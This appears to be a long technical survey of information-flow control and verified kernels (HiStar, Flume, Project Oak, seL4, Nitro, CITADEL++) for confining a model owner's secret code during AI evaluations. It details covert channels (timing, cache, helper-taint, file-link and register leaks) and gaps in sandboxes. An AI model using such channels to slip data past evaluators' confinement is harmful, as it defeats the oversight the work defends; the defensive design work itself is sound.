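A program can also leak a secret bit by stopping if the bit is 0 and looping forever if it is 1. Anyone who learns whether the program has stopped then learns the bit. An operating system normally lets other programs see whether a program has stopped, because they need to know when they can reuse its memory.

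### A virus scanner that cannot send files

HiStar is an experimental operating system from Stanford and UCLA that enforces labels on whole programs. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) describes using it to confine ClamAV, the virus scanner that Ryoan's designers later used as a stand-in for secret code. ClamAV's more than 40,000 lines of code would take a long time to audit and needed updating at short notice. The scanner also started helper programs to unpack files, and a separate program fetched descriptions of new viruses from the network. On Linux, a malicious scanner could copy a user's files to the shared temporary folder, and the update program could then send them out, hidden in the contents, order or timing of its requests.

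HiStar's labels became simpler over time. In the version described by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues (2011), the label $u_r$ keeps the user's files secret. A second label, $u_w$, protects them from changes, so a program without $u_w$ can't write to a file that has it.

| Component | Label | Label it may remove |
|---|---|---|
| User's files | $\{u_r, u_w\}$ | None |
| Scanner and its helpers | $\{u_r\}$ | None |
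| `wrap`, a small program that starts the scanner | Empty | $u_r$ |
| Network | Empty | None |

The user runs `wrap`, which creates a private folder for temporary files and starts the scanner with the label $u_r$. When the scanner opens one of the user's files, HiStar's kernel (the core of the operating system) finds $u_r$ in both labels and allows the read. The kernel blocks the scanner from changing the file because the scanner lacks $u_w$. It also blocks the scanner from sending the contents to the network or the update program, because neither has $u_r$. Any helper the scanner starts must carry at least the scanner's secrecy label. When the scanner finishes, `wrap` reads the result, removes the label and prints the result on the user's screen.

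The user therefore has to trust the kernel and the 110 lines of `wrap`, but not ClamAV. Even if an update replaced the scanner with hostile code, that code could not send files out. The same rule applies to secret inference code in an evaluation, because the kernel compares labels and never examines the program.

Any program in HiStar can create a label, and at first only that program may remove it. In older military systems, a security administrator controlled the labels. An owner and an evaluator could hardly agree on such an administrator, so it helps that each can create its own label. In the 2006 version, `wrap` creates a new label to isolate the scanner.

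### How the kernel enforces the rule

Linux gives programs many ways to affect one another, and a designer would have to add a label check to each. HiStar's kernel has only six kinds of object: threads, address spaces, stretches of memory, containers that work like folders, network devices, and gates through which one program calls another. A library builds files, processes and the rest of a Unix system from these objects. It has no special rights, so a bug in it can harm only the programs that trigger it.

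Each object has a label, and the kernel compares labels whenever a program asks to read or change one. Writing to an object also requires permission to read it, because a program can usually tell whether its write succeeded. For shared memory, the kernel checks the labels when a program first gains access and removes that access if the labels change.

Zeldovich and colleagues also closed some less obvious channels. Normally a file survives as long as some program holds a link to it. A malicious scanner could therefore signal a bit by keeping or dropping a link to the virus database, and the update program could read the bit by testing whether the database still existed. In HiStar, a program has to name an object together with the container that holds the link. The update program can't read the scanner's containers, so it can't use the scanner's links. The kernel also generates identity numbers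 by encrypting a counter, because a program could otherwise use the numbers to work out how many labels another program had created.

HiStar's 2006 kernel had 15,200 lines of C and 150 lines of assembly. By 2011, the kernel had grown to about 20,000 lines, including device drivers. HiStar has no all-powerful administrator account. An administrator can delete a user's data to free space, but can't read it without the right label.

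Zeldovich and colleagues compared HiStar with Linux on identical computers:

| Task | HiStar | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a 100-megabyte file for viruses | 18.7 s | 18.7 s |
| Download 100 megabytes | 9.1 s | 9.0 s |
| Compile the HiStar kernel | 6.2 s | 4.7 s |
| Read 10,000 small files from disk | 6.49 s | 1.86 s |
| Start a trivial program and wait for it to finish | 1.35 ms | 0.18 ms |

The scan took 18.7 seconds with or without `wrap`. A scanner spends most of its time computing in its own memory, where the kernel has nothing to check, and the same would be true of a model server. Starting a program was slow because HiStar's library needed 317 kernel calls to do it, compared with 9 on Linux. A faster method specific to HiStar took 0.47 milliseconds. The disk reads were slow because of where files were placed on the disk, not because of labels.

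### Channels that HiStar leaves open

A tainted program can still signal through the load it puts on the processor, as in Lampson's example. HiStar didn't limit processor use, though its designers hoped to add limits. They called timing channels a more serious problem that they didn't know how to solve, since many network services have to reply quickly and an outsider can time the replies.

HiStar's Unix library is also designed to allow some leaks. It can let a tainted program announce that it is about to exit, ask for more storage, or create a file whose name others can see. A file name can hold a lot of text, so a careful user would turn off that last permission. `wrap` grants the scanner none of the three. It also stops the scanner after a set time, which limits how long the scanner can signal through any remaining channel.

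The declassifier is harder to get right than one might expect from its 110 lines. `wrap` shows the scanner's result only to the user, who may see the files anyway. In their 2011 paper, Zeldovich and colleagues warn that it would be difficult to safely publish even one bit of that result, such as whether any file has a virus. A hostile scanner could encode any bit of the user's data in its verdict. An evaluator that publishes whether a model passed a test takes the same risk.

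### Private queries to a private database

In another HiStar example, both sides have secrets. A phone book service lets people look up one number at a time but not copy the whole list, and its users don't want it to remember whom they looked up. This is similar to an evaluation, where the owner's model is the phone book and the evaluator's questions are the lookups.

The caller creates a new label, $x$, and enters the service through a gate while carrying $x$. The caller's thread runs the service's code and can read the phone book, but the kernel stops it from changing anything that lacks $x$, which includes all of the service's memory. So the thread makes a copy of that memory with $x$ added and continues in the copy. There it finds the number but can't pass any information about the query to the original service. When the thread returns, it regains the right to remove $x$, and the caller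 can use the answer.

The caller has to supply the storage for the copy, because if the service supplied it, the amount used could reveal information about the query. Zeldovich and colleagues note that the method suits services that keep no state between calls. A model server could use the method if the system copied only the memory that changes, much as Ryoan restores only modified pages.

### Asbestos and Flume

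HiStar took its labels from Asbestos, a prototype that Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues describe in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*. When an Asbestos program received a secret message, the kernel raised its label automatically. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, show how two programs can exploit this. Suppose a tainted program is leaking the bits 01 to an untainted one, which starts two untainted helpers, one for each bit. The sender messages the first helper to signal a 0 and doesn't message the second, to signal a 1. The first helper is now tainted and can't report back. The second receives nothing before an agreed deadline, so it reports a 1, and the receiver records a 0 for the helper that didn't report. With more helpers, this channel could carry kilobits per second. It fails in HiStar and Flume because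 each helper there has to set its own label before it can detect whether a message is coming.

*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, by Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), describes Flume, which brings labels to existing operating systems. Flume runs on Linux and OpenBSD and replaces most of a confined program's system calls with requests to a monitor that checks labels. The researchers moved the security rules of MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of Python, into a module of about a thousand lines. Reading pages became 43% slower and writing them 34% slower. Flume could run more existing software than HiStar, but its users also have to trust all of Linux. Krohn and Tromer later proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume. The proof doesn't show that the real code follows the model, and the model leaves out the processor, memory and disk.

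### Project Oak

With all three systems, the user still has to trust whoever runs the machine. Google's Project Oak combined information-flow control with enclaves. In Oak's early form, an application consisted of WebAssembly modules that exchanged messages through a runtime, which checked labels before delivering each message.

Project Oak's older README, the introductory page of its code repository, describes a plan to attach policies to data entering the system and enforce them as the data moves between enclaves. The README classes third-party developers as untrusted, Oak's own code as trusted but verifiable, and the enclave's manufacturer as trusted. This matches an evaluator's needs quite well, because the owner's secret module would be untrusted.

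A later README describes a simpler plan and doesn't mention policies on data. Project Oak now runs a "Trusted Application" in an enclave and uses attestation to show users which program is running. A procedure called transparent release links that program to published source code. Oak also supplies a small operating system, the Oak Restricted Kernel, and narrow communication interfaces, to make it feasible to review all the code in the enclave. It now classes the application's developers as "trusted-but-transparent" rather than "untrusted". Google (2023) was already describing Oak this way in June 2023 and encouraging open-source projects to publish unforgeable records of how they had built their programs.

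Neither README gives a reason for the change. Labels are most useful when data passes between many programs whose authors don't trust one another. A service that runs one small public program and replies only to the user who sent the request has little need for them. Labels also make more work for developers, who have to choose one for every module and channel. Either reason might have been enough for Google to make the change.

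The later design brings back the evaluator's original problem, because an owner that won't publish its inference code can't use transparent release. Both versions also leave it to chip manufacturers to deal with side channels. An owner hosting its own evaluation could therefore have used a memory channel like the one Google researchers later measured in the advertising servers, regardless of the labels Oak had attached to the data.

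### An evaluation with two labels

Suppose an evaluation runs on a HiStar-like system inside an enclave. The owner's weights and inference code carry the label W, and the evaluator's questions carry Q. Only the owner's declassifier may remove W, and only the evaluator's may remove Q. The four possible labels form a small lattice:

```
                   {W, Q}   answers, caches, crash reports
                  /      \
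weights, code  {W}        {Q}  questions, marking scheme
                  \      /
                    { }     network, published results
```

The server starts with the label {W} and loads the weights. It can then write to the owner's log file, which also has the label {W}. Before the server reads a question, it must add Q to its label, and the kernel then blocks writes to the log. Everything the server produces after that carries both W and Q, including its cache and any crash report.

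An answer can leave through the network only after both labels are gone. Flume has the same rule: a program with several secrecy labels needs separate consent for each before it can publish anything. The rights in the evaluation could be divided like this:

| Component | May remove W | May remove Q | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | No | No | Answer the questions |
| Owner's declassifier | Yes | No | Check that the answers don't contain pieces of the weights |
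| Evaluator's declassifier | No | Yes | Encrypt the answers for the evaluator and release the agreed results |

The owner's declassifier first removes W from an answer. This declassifier can also be secret, because Q still prevents it from sending anything to the owner. The evaluator's declassifier then encrypts the answer and removes Q, so the host can carry the answer without being able to read it. HiStar already had a similar program, a VPN client that changed the labels on data as it encrypted or decrypted it. The evaluator could also run a secret grading program before the owner's declassifier removes W. W would then stop the grading program from sending out information about the model.

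If the server crashes, its crash report carries both labels, and the owner can read it only if the evaluator agrees to remove Q. The evaluator would probably refuse a full copy of the server's memory but might accept an error code from a short list. The owner also needs the evaluator's agreement to learn the score.

The two sides could also write one release program together, for example to publish the percentage of correct answers. HiStar's login procedure shows how they could safely give it both sets of rights. The login program and the user's password checker don't trust each other, but they need to create a shared counter of failed attempts, which requires rights from both. They agree in advance on 30 lines of assembly code. The login program stores this code in memory that the kernel marks as unchangeable, and the password checker compares it with the agreed version before lending its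 rights. In an enclave, each side could check the release program's hash before lending its rights.

### Enforcement by kernel, runtime or language

HiStar and Flume attach labels to whole programs or threads, while early Oak attached them to WebAssembly modules. Some programming languages attach them to individual variables. Jif, a language based on Java, checks most labels when it compiles a program, and can allow only a single function to declassify data. Compile-time checking goes back to *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), which proposed that compilers prove that a program's public results don't depend on its secret inputs. LIO, a Haskell library, checks labels while the program runs, and raises a program's label as it reads more secret data.

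| Enforced by | Examples | What the owner must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | HiStar, Flume | A compiled program that runs on that system |
| Runtime | Early Project Oak | A program compiled to WebAssembly |
| Language | Jif, LIO | Source code written for the language or library |

An operating system or a runtime can confine code that the evaluator can't read, because it checks only the program's communication with the outside. A Jif compiler, by contrast, has to examine the source. The owner could run a public compiler inside the enclave, much as the Gemini pilot's checker examined redacted Python, and the evaluator would learn only whether the code passed. But the owner would have to rewrite its server in Jif, and the compiler still couldn't check native libraries or GPU kernels. Denning adds that such a check fails if the language lets a program access memory past the end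 of an array.

Variable-level labels leave less for the declassifiers to do. In HiStar, a server that has read one question carries Q on everything it writes, including a harmless count of its restarts. A language that labels variables can distinguish that count from data derived from the question. *Laminar* combines the methods by using one set of labels for files and sockets and for data inside a program. It notes that language systems give no guarantees about files and sockets, while operating systems are inefficient at following data through a program's internal structures. An evaluator could use the labels inside the owner's program only if it could check them, so for secret code it would have to rely on the labels on files and sockets.

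That layer has to be correct, and HiStar's designers gave small size as the main reason to trust theirs. Nobody proved that its 15,000 lines of code enforce the rule, and a single missing label check could have let ClamAV send out every file it scanned.

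## What the seL4 proofs guarantee

seL4 is an operating-system kernel about as small as HiStar's, and its developers have proved mathematically that its code enforces its access rules. It uses capabilities instead of labels. A capability is an unforgeable token for one object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, and a program can use an object only if it holds a capability for it. An evaluator can therefore find out where its questions could go by checking which program starts with which capabilities.

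seL4 is proved secure only under certain conditions. The proof that matters most for an evaluation covers a single processor core, excludes devices such as GPUs that access memory directly, and leaves out timing.

### Capabilities in a microkernel

The Linux kernel includes device drivers, file systems and network software, all of which have full control of the machine. Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code and thousands of faults. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full control of the hardware and runs the rest as ordinary programs. seL4, a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines, manages threads, memory protection, messages and interrupts. It has no file system or network software and almost no drivers, so anyone who builds a system on it has to supply them.

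*seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, explains that the kernel keeps capabilities in its own protected memory and that a program refers to each one by its position. A program can make up a position, but the kernel rejects the request if there is no capability there. When the machine starts, the first program holds capabilities for everything. It creates the other programs, gives each one the capabilities it needs, and then destroys itself.

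### A layout for an evaluation

Suppose an evaluator builds a machine with five components. Each has some private memory, and they exchange data through five shared buffers. In this table, R means that a component may read a buffer and RW that it may also write to it:

| Component | Incoming | Questions | GPU buffer | Answers | Outgoing | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network stack | RW | – | – | – | R | Network card |
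| Question source | R | RW | – | – | – | None |
| Owner's server | – | R | RW | RW | – | None |
| GPU driver | – | – | RW | – | – | GPU |
| Output filter | – | – | – | R | RW | None |

The question source and the output filter are small public programs that hold the evaluator's encryption keys. The network stack handles only encrypted data. The owner supplies the server and perhaps the GPU driver, and nobody else has to read either.

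A question arrives encrypted in the incoming buffer. The question source decrypts it and writes it to the question buffer. The server reads it, computes an answer using the GPU, and writes the answer to the answer buffer. The filter first copies the answer into its private memory, so that the server can't change it after the filter has checked it. The filter then pads the copy to a fixed length, encrypts it for the evaluator, and puts it in the outgoing buffer.

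Microkit, a framework for building systems on seL4, lets developers write such a layout in a text file. The server's entry might look like this:

```xml
<protection_domain name="server">
    <program_image path="server.elf" />
    <map mr="questions" vaddr="0x10000000" perms="r" />
    <map mr="gpu"       vaddr="0x20000000" perms="rw" />
    <map mr="answers"   vaddr="0x30000000" perms="rw" />
</protection_domain>
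```

Each `map` line gives the server access to one buffer, at a specified address and with specified rights. The evaluator can review the file without seeing inside `server.elf`, the owner's compiled program. Someone would have to add a line to let the server write to the outgoing buffer, and the evaluator would notice it.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, has built a similar system, a secure access device that connected one terminal to several networks with different levels of secrecy, one at a time. The device was meant to prevent any data from passing between the networks.

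### Which exits the layout closes

Of the eight ways out of an inference server, the layout closes three simply because the server lacks a capability, and a fourth if the evaluator also removes seL4's debugging calls:

| Exit | What the server lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The network card and its two buffers | Closed |
| Disk | Any disk | Closed |
| Logs and crash dumps | A log file or a screen | Closed if nobody enables seL4's debugging calls |
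| Shared memory | Any buffer outside its row of the table | Closed |
| GPU memory and links | Direct control of the GPU, though the driver has it | Open without further hardware |
| State kept between requests | Nothing, because it uses its own memory | Open |
| Timing and size of outputs | Nothing, because it must answer | The filter hides the size but not the timing |
| The outputs themselves | Nothing, because it must answer | Only the evaluator can decrypt them |

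The machine needs no disk during the test, because the first program loads the owner's weights before any question arrives. Logs need more care, because seL4 has a debugging call that lets any program print a character on the console without a capability. The evaluator has to compile the kernel without that call. When a program crashes, seL4 sends a short report to whichever component has the capability to receive it, and the evaluator can make the filter that component.

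To erase earlier questions, the evaluator would need a sixth component that restores the server's memory, as Ryoan does. That component would control everything the server holds, including the weights, so the owner would have to trust it too.

### Proof that the code follows its specification

All of this depends on seL4 enforcing its rules correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) completed the first of its proofs, called functional correctness. They wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do and proved that the C code never does anything else. Let $s$ be a starting state and $a$ a sequence of events, such as system calls. If $C(s,a)$ is the set of states that the C code can reach and $A(s,a)$ is the set that the specification allows, then

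$$C(s,a)\subseteq A(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

If the specification refuses a request from a program without the right capability, no sequence of calls can make the C code grant it. Testing could cover only some of those sequences. The proof also rules out common faults such as writing past the end of an array.

Heiser puts the work at 11 person-years, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. The team wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, and a computer checks every step. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a violation of functional correctness in the verified code since 2009. This is a much better record than Wasmtime's, though seL4 also does far less.

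The original proof assumed that the C compiler was correct. A later tool compares the compiled machine code with the C code, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this further proof for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

Functional correctness doesn't guarantee that programs are isolated from each other, because the specification itself could let every program read everything. The developers therefore proved two further theorems about the specification, and the functional correctness proof extends both to the C code.

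### Integrity and information flow

Sewell and colleagues completed the integrity proof in 2011. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, a running component can change only what its capabilities allow. A companion theorem shows that a component can't acquire more authority than the initial layout permits, provided no component has the right to pass capabilities to another. In the evaluation, the server can therefore never write to the network stack's memory, however many kernel calls it makes.

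Information could still reach the network stack without the server writing to the stack's memory. For example, the stack might make a kernel call that returns an error only if the server has used a certain object. In 2013, Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference that rules out such leaks.

Their theorem compares two possible states of the machine, $s$ and $t$. Let $p$ be a component that might learn a secret and $r$ the component that is running. Write $r \to p$ if the layout allows $r$ to send information to $p$, and $s \sim_p t$ if the two states are the same in everything $p$ can read. Suppose the two states have the same schedule. If the machine then goes from $s$ to $s'$ or from $t$ to $t'$, the theorem guarantees that

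$$s \sim_p t \ \text{ and }\ (r \to p \implies s \sim_r t)\quad\text{together imply}\quad s' \sim_p t'.$$

Let $p$ be the network stack and $r$ the owner's server. The layout does not connect them directly. Let $s$ and $t$ be states that differ only in the question the server has read. After the server's turn, everything the network stack can read is the same in both cases, whatever the server did.

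The filter runs next and may send data to the network stack, so the theorem allows any information in the filter to reach the network stack. The theorem would still hold if the filter failed to encrypt the answers. The evaluator therefore has to check the code of both the filter and the question source, though both can be short.

Murray and colleagues assume a demanding attacker. Every program that runs after start-up may be malicious, the programs may work together, and they may know the whole kernel and layout. But the theorem applies only to a carefully configured machine:

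- It has one processor core.
- The kernel follows a fixed schedule, with time slices that don't depend on how much work each component has. Otherwise the server could send a signal by using more or less time.
- Only the timer may interrupt the processor. Drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead.
- Components in different partitions communicate through shared memory and one-way notifications. An ordinary seL4 message makes the sender wait for the receiver, so the receiver can signal back by delaying.
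- No component can delete the last capability for a shared object. Deleting the last one destroys the object, which another component could notice.
- No device accesses memory directly.

The team found the deletion problem while working on the proof, and nobody had explicitly considered it before. They solve it by having the first program store a spare copy of each shared capability where no component can reach it. HiStar had a similar problem with links to files. The proof took about 51 person-months, much less than the functional correctness proof, because the team could work with the specification instead of the C code.

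Components can still detect each other's existence, the schedule and the time. Since the server and the GPU driver need to communicate in both directions, the evaluator should treat them as one partition and assume that any information in one can reach the other.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs apply only to certain processors and settings. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them, and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm has since been added to the list of finished work:

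| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Information flow | Includes support for virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | No | No | No |

Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original project, completed the new Arm proof, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. But the Gemini pilot ran on an Intel processor, and its 2024 rehearsal ran on an AMD one. On those processors, an evaluator would have a proof that seL4 follows its specification, but no proof that the specification prevents the questions from leaking.

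Even on a verified configuration, the proofs do not cover all of the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the unproven code includes about 340 lines of assembly on Arm and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its manual describes and that nobody has tampered with it. An owner that hosts the machine could violate that assumption with a probe or a soldering iron.

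In July 2026, the developers fixed several faults in this unproved code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one in which the code that switches between programs on Arm processors didn't properly save and restore the `PAR_EL1` register, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The Foundation rates this as a medium threat to integrity. An evaluator should worry about it more, because two cooperating guests could probably have used the register to pass data, whatever capabilities they held.

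Murray and colleagues had warned of this kind of fault in 2013. They wrote that if somebody moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between programs, the proof might still hold even though programs could communicate through those registers.

The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers thank Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. Evaluators test Anthropic's models, so the worry that a model owner might be the first to find faults in the evaluator's sandbox applies to seL4 as well as to Wasmtime.

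### Time protection

Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches and its branch predictors, whose guesses Spectre attacks exploit. The server could send the network stack a 1 by filling the cache and a 0 by leaving it alone. After a 1, the network stack's data has been pushed out of the cache, so its memory accesses take longer when it runs next. The 2013 theorem doesn't exclude this, because the server hasn't written to any forbidden memory.

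Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argues that operating systems should routinely prevent such leaks, just as they protect memory. Ge built a prototype in seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 (Intel and AMD) processors. The prototype combines three measures.

The kernel divides the larger caches between components. A page of memory can use only certain parts of such a cache, and programmers call pages that compete for the same part pages of the same colour. In a simple cache, the number of colours is

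$$\frac{\text{cache size}}{\text{places for each address}\times\text{page size}}.$$

A cache of 1 megabyte with 16 places for each address and pages of 4 kilobytes has 16 colours. If the kernel gives 12 of them to the server and 4 to the other components, the server can't push their data out of the cache. Each group of components also needs its own copy of the kernel's code, since the kernel uses the cache.

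The kernel can't divide the small caches and predictors inside a core in this way, so it flushes (clears) them before switching to a component in another partition.

Flushing creates a new channel, because a cache full of modified data takes longer to clear. If a flush took between 5 and 50 microseconds, the server could delay the next component by up to 45 microseconds, which is easy to measure. The kernel prevents this by padding, which means always waiting until the longest possible flush would have finished. With time slices of 10 milliseconds, a wait of 50 microseconds would use about half a percent of the processor's time. Programs would also run more slowly after each switch while they refilled the caches, and a server with fewer colours would have less cache and memory.

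Padding must also cover delays from kernel calls. Murray and colleagues noted that a component could delay the switch at the end of its time slice by making a call just beforehand, because seL4 doesn't respond to the timer during most of a call.

The kernel can flush only what the processor lets it flush. Mainstream processors have no instruction that reliably resets every predictor and prefetcher, and manufacturers don't document all of these components. Time protection therefore needs some hardware support. Colouring and flushing also don't prevent interference through the memory bus. A program on one core can slow down a program on another by using the bus heavily, and this leaves nothing behind for the kernel to clear.

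The theory of preventing timing channels has advanced further than the finished proof. In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought that timing channels on ordinary hardware could only be slowed, not fully prevented. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) aims to rule them out. It models colouring, flushing and padding mathematically, in a form that researchers can connect to seL4's existing information-flow proofs.

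Heiser wrote in March 2026 that work on timing was still in progress. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney reports that a new approach to the proof breaks fewer existing proofs. His group has also built one-way communication for Cheshire, a RISC-V system. The design is meant to prevent the receiver from signalling back through timing, but the group has not yet proved that it does.

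Time protection would prevent the server from signalling to other components on the same core, but the host could still see when each encrypted answer left the machine.

### Running a model server on seL4

A typical model server uses Python, PyTorch and NVIDIA's software, all of which are built to run on Linux. The evaluator could run a complete copy of Linux as a guest in a virtual machine on seL4. Nobody would have to trust the guest, because seL4 would treat it like any other component. The owner could keep its server almost unchanged, which Ryoan and WebAssembly don't allow.

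The GPU is harder to accommodate because it uses direct memory access (DMA), so it reads and writes the computer's memory without going through the processor's memory protection. A server that could choose where the GPU writes could copy a question straight into the outgoing buffer, and the capabilities in the layout would not prevent it. The seL4 Foundation's list of assumptions therefore requires developers to verify the driver of any device that uses DMA.

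Verifying drivers may be feasible for simple devices. Heiser describes an Ethernet driver that a second-year student wrote for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. The driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device. At the 2026 summit, Gus O'Hanley of the company Galois reported verifying an existing Ethernet driver written in C. Nobody is likely to verify a data-centre GPU driver soon.

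Another approach is to use LionsOS, which can run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine and use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can access. One of its example designs, for a shop's payment terminal, runs a Linux graphics driver this way. An evaluator could put the owner's server and the GPU driver in the same Linux guest and let the GPU access only that guest's memory. This would lose little isolation, because the server and driver already have to share information.

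Confining the GPU would then depend on the IOMMU and the code that configures it. The verified configurations don't include either, and UNSW's researchers were still working on a clean model of IOMMU support in 2026.

seL4's proofs don't cover its support for virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, which LionsOS can now use to run Linux and Windows guests. Version 16.0.0 of seL4 fixed a critical fault in this feature that let a malicious guest run its own code with the kernel's full powers. The guest needed help from the virtual machine monitor, the program that manages it. In an evaluation, the monitor would be public code, so the model owner would first have to take it over.

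The restriction to one core is a serious limit, since a busy model server uses many. seL4 can already run on several cores, but that configuration has no proof. It also requires a lock, which Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reported at the 2026 summit can make important kernel operations take about 50% longer. Zhu's group prefers to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, and a proof for that design is in progress. Until that proof is finished, an evaluator could run a small model slowly on one core, because the GPU does most of the arithmetic.

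To protect the questions from the host, seL4 would also have to run inside an enclave. Alexander Weidinger of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has booted seL4 as a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor and is adding attestation. But an AMD confidential virtual machine normally can't start virtual machines of its own, so the plan to run Linux as a guest would need to change. The proofs also don't cover the host's software, which would run beneath seL4. The memory channel that Zhang and colleagues measured in Google's advertising servers would remain open on the AMD processors that have it.

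Some of these gaps may close within a few years. Neutrality, a European company, is developing Atoll, a cloud platform that extends seL4's proofs and hardware support. For now, an evaluator can hardly have both a proved kernel and a fast model server on the same machine.

### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a small Rust program with a proof of isolation, the Nitro Isolation Engine, to keep customers' virtual machines apart on large cloud servers. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* announces that the engine runs on all AWS machines with the Arm-based Graviton5 processor. The rest of AWS's hypervisor sits above the engine and must go through it to access a virtual machine's memory, processor registers or devices, so a fault in the larger hypervisor shouldn't expose a customer's data.

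*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, which the team checked with Isabelle, the proof software seL4's developers also use. The proofs cover functional correctness, integrity and a form of noninterference that permits agreed releases of data. AWS also verified the locks that coordinate work on several cores, while seL4's finished proofs do not address such coordination.

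Saidi writes that AWS's proofs cover the operations that start, run and stop a virtual machine, and assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Neither Saidi nor Mulligan lists protection against timing channels among the proved properties. Anyone can download and check seL4's code and proofs, while AWS has only announced plans to let third parties inspect its own.

The bigger difference for an evaluation is that the Nitro Isolation Engine, like an enclave, doesn't restrict what the owner's server sends out of its virtual machine, so the evaluator would still need a sandbox inside the virtual machine. The engine does keep outsiders from reading the virtual machine's memory, which would help if the owner rented the machine from AWS and the evaluator trusted AWS as an independent host.

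## CITADEL++, Cabin and Erebor, sandboxes inside confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host but doesn't restrict what its own software sends out, so several research groups have built sandboxes that run inside one. These sandboxes let an owner keep much more of its usual software than Ryoan or WebAssembly would. CITADEL++ has trained a confined model on an NVIDIA H100, and Erebor has run a language model with 7 billion parameters. The designs differ mainly in whether the evaluator has to trust the guest kernel, the operating-system kernel (usually Linux) inside the virtual machine.

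### From a protected process to a whole machine

Secret code in a protected process, such as an Intel SGX enclave, shares memory and privileges with the trusted code that should control it, as Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2025) explain in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*. This is why Ryoan had to restrict the secret code's machine instructions. A confidential virtual machine has its own operating system, so it can separate programs in the usual way. The kernel runs with full privileges and decides which memory, files and connections each ordinary program can reach.

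The evaluator's trusted software and the owner's secret code can therefore run as separate programs. Native Client's 4-gigabyte limit no longer applies, most Linux software runs unchanged, and the virtual machine can use a GPU that has a confidential mode.

Language models need this flexibility. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) note in *IOValve* that the software for training these models is large and changes quickly, which makes it harder to keep the training data confidential. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) gives an example of language-model inference in which one confidential virtual machine contains a sandbox and a small enclave for users' private keys. Thijsman describes a similar two-layer design for organisations that bring sensitive data and proprietary code to the same computation.

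The drawback is a much larger trusted computing base. If the secret code exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it may take over the whole virtual machine and open any connection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, count about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel between May 2024 and May 2026. Many of these are in drivers and features that a particular virtual machine doesn't use, but a hostile owner needs only one that works.

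### CITADEL++ and secret training code

Chen and colleagues built CITADEL++ at Nokia Bell Labs and two universities. It lets a company train a secret model on other organisations' private data. For example, a biotechnology company could train a drug-design model on records from several hospitals. In an earlier system, Citadel, the hospitals had to be able to inspect the code that read their records, but CITADEL++ confines that code instead.

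The company divides its training code into two parts. One part reads the records and calculates gradients, which are lists of numbers used to adjust each of the model's parameters. The other part combines the gradients and updates the model. Each hospital's records go to a separate confidential virtual machine with its own copy of the gradient code, and the updating code runs in another confidential virtual machine.

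In each round of training, CITADEL++'s trusted service code starts a new, unprivileged process for the gradient code and gives it only the records for that round. Linux namespaces, which give a process a private view of part of the system, block most of the ways the gradient code could leak data. The process has its own network namespace and can communicate only with the service code that started it. It has a clean private file system, so it can't overwrite the service code or leave a file for the next round. It also has its own namespace for communication between processes, which blocks shared memory and message queues. Because each round starts with a new process, CITADEL++ doesn't need to erase secrets by restoring a module's memory, as Ryoan did.

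The gradients have to leave, and the company's updating code receives them. Hostile code could sometimes reconstruct records from exact gradients, so the service code first passes them through what Chen and colleagues call a privacy barrier. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. A trusted component in another enclave then draws random noise $\xi$ and splits it into masks $m_1,\dots,m_n$ that add up to $\xi$. Each hospital's machine adds its mask to its gradient $g_i$, and the updating code can recover only the noisy total:

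$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i+m_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i+\xi.$$

Suppose two hospitals have gradients of 3 and 5, and their masks are 1,042 and −1,041.6. The updating code receives 1,045 and −1,036.6. Neither number is informative alone, but they add up to 8.4, which is the true total of 8 plus noise of 0.4.

Every round still reveals a little, so a trusted component keeps count and stops training at an agreed limit. The service that holds the decryption keys discards them after handing them out, so the company can't start a second session without the hospitals.

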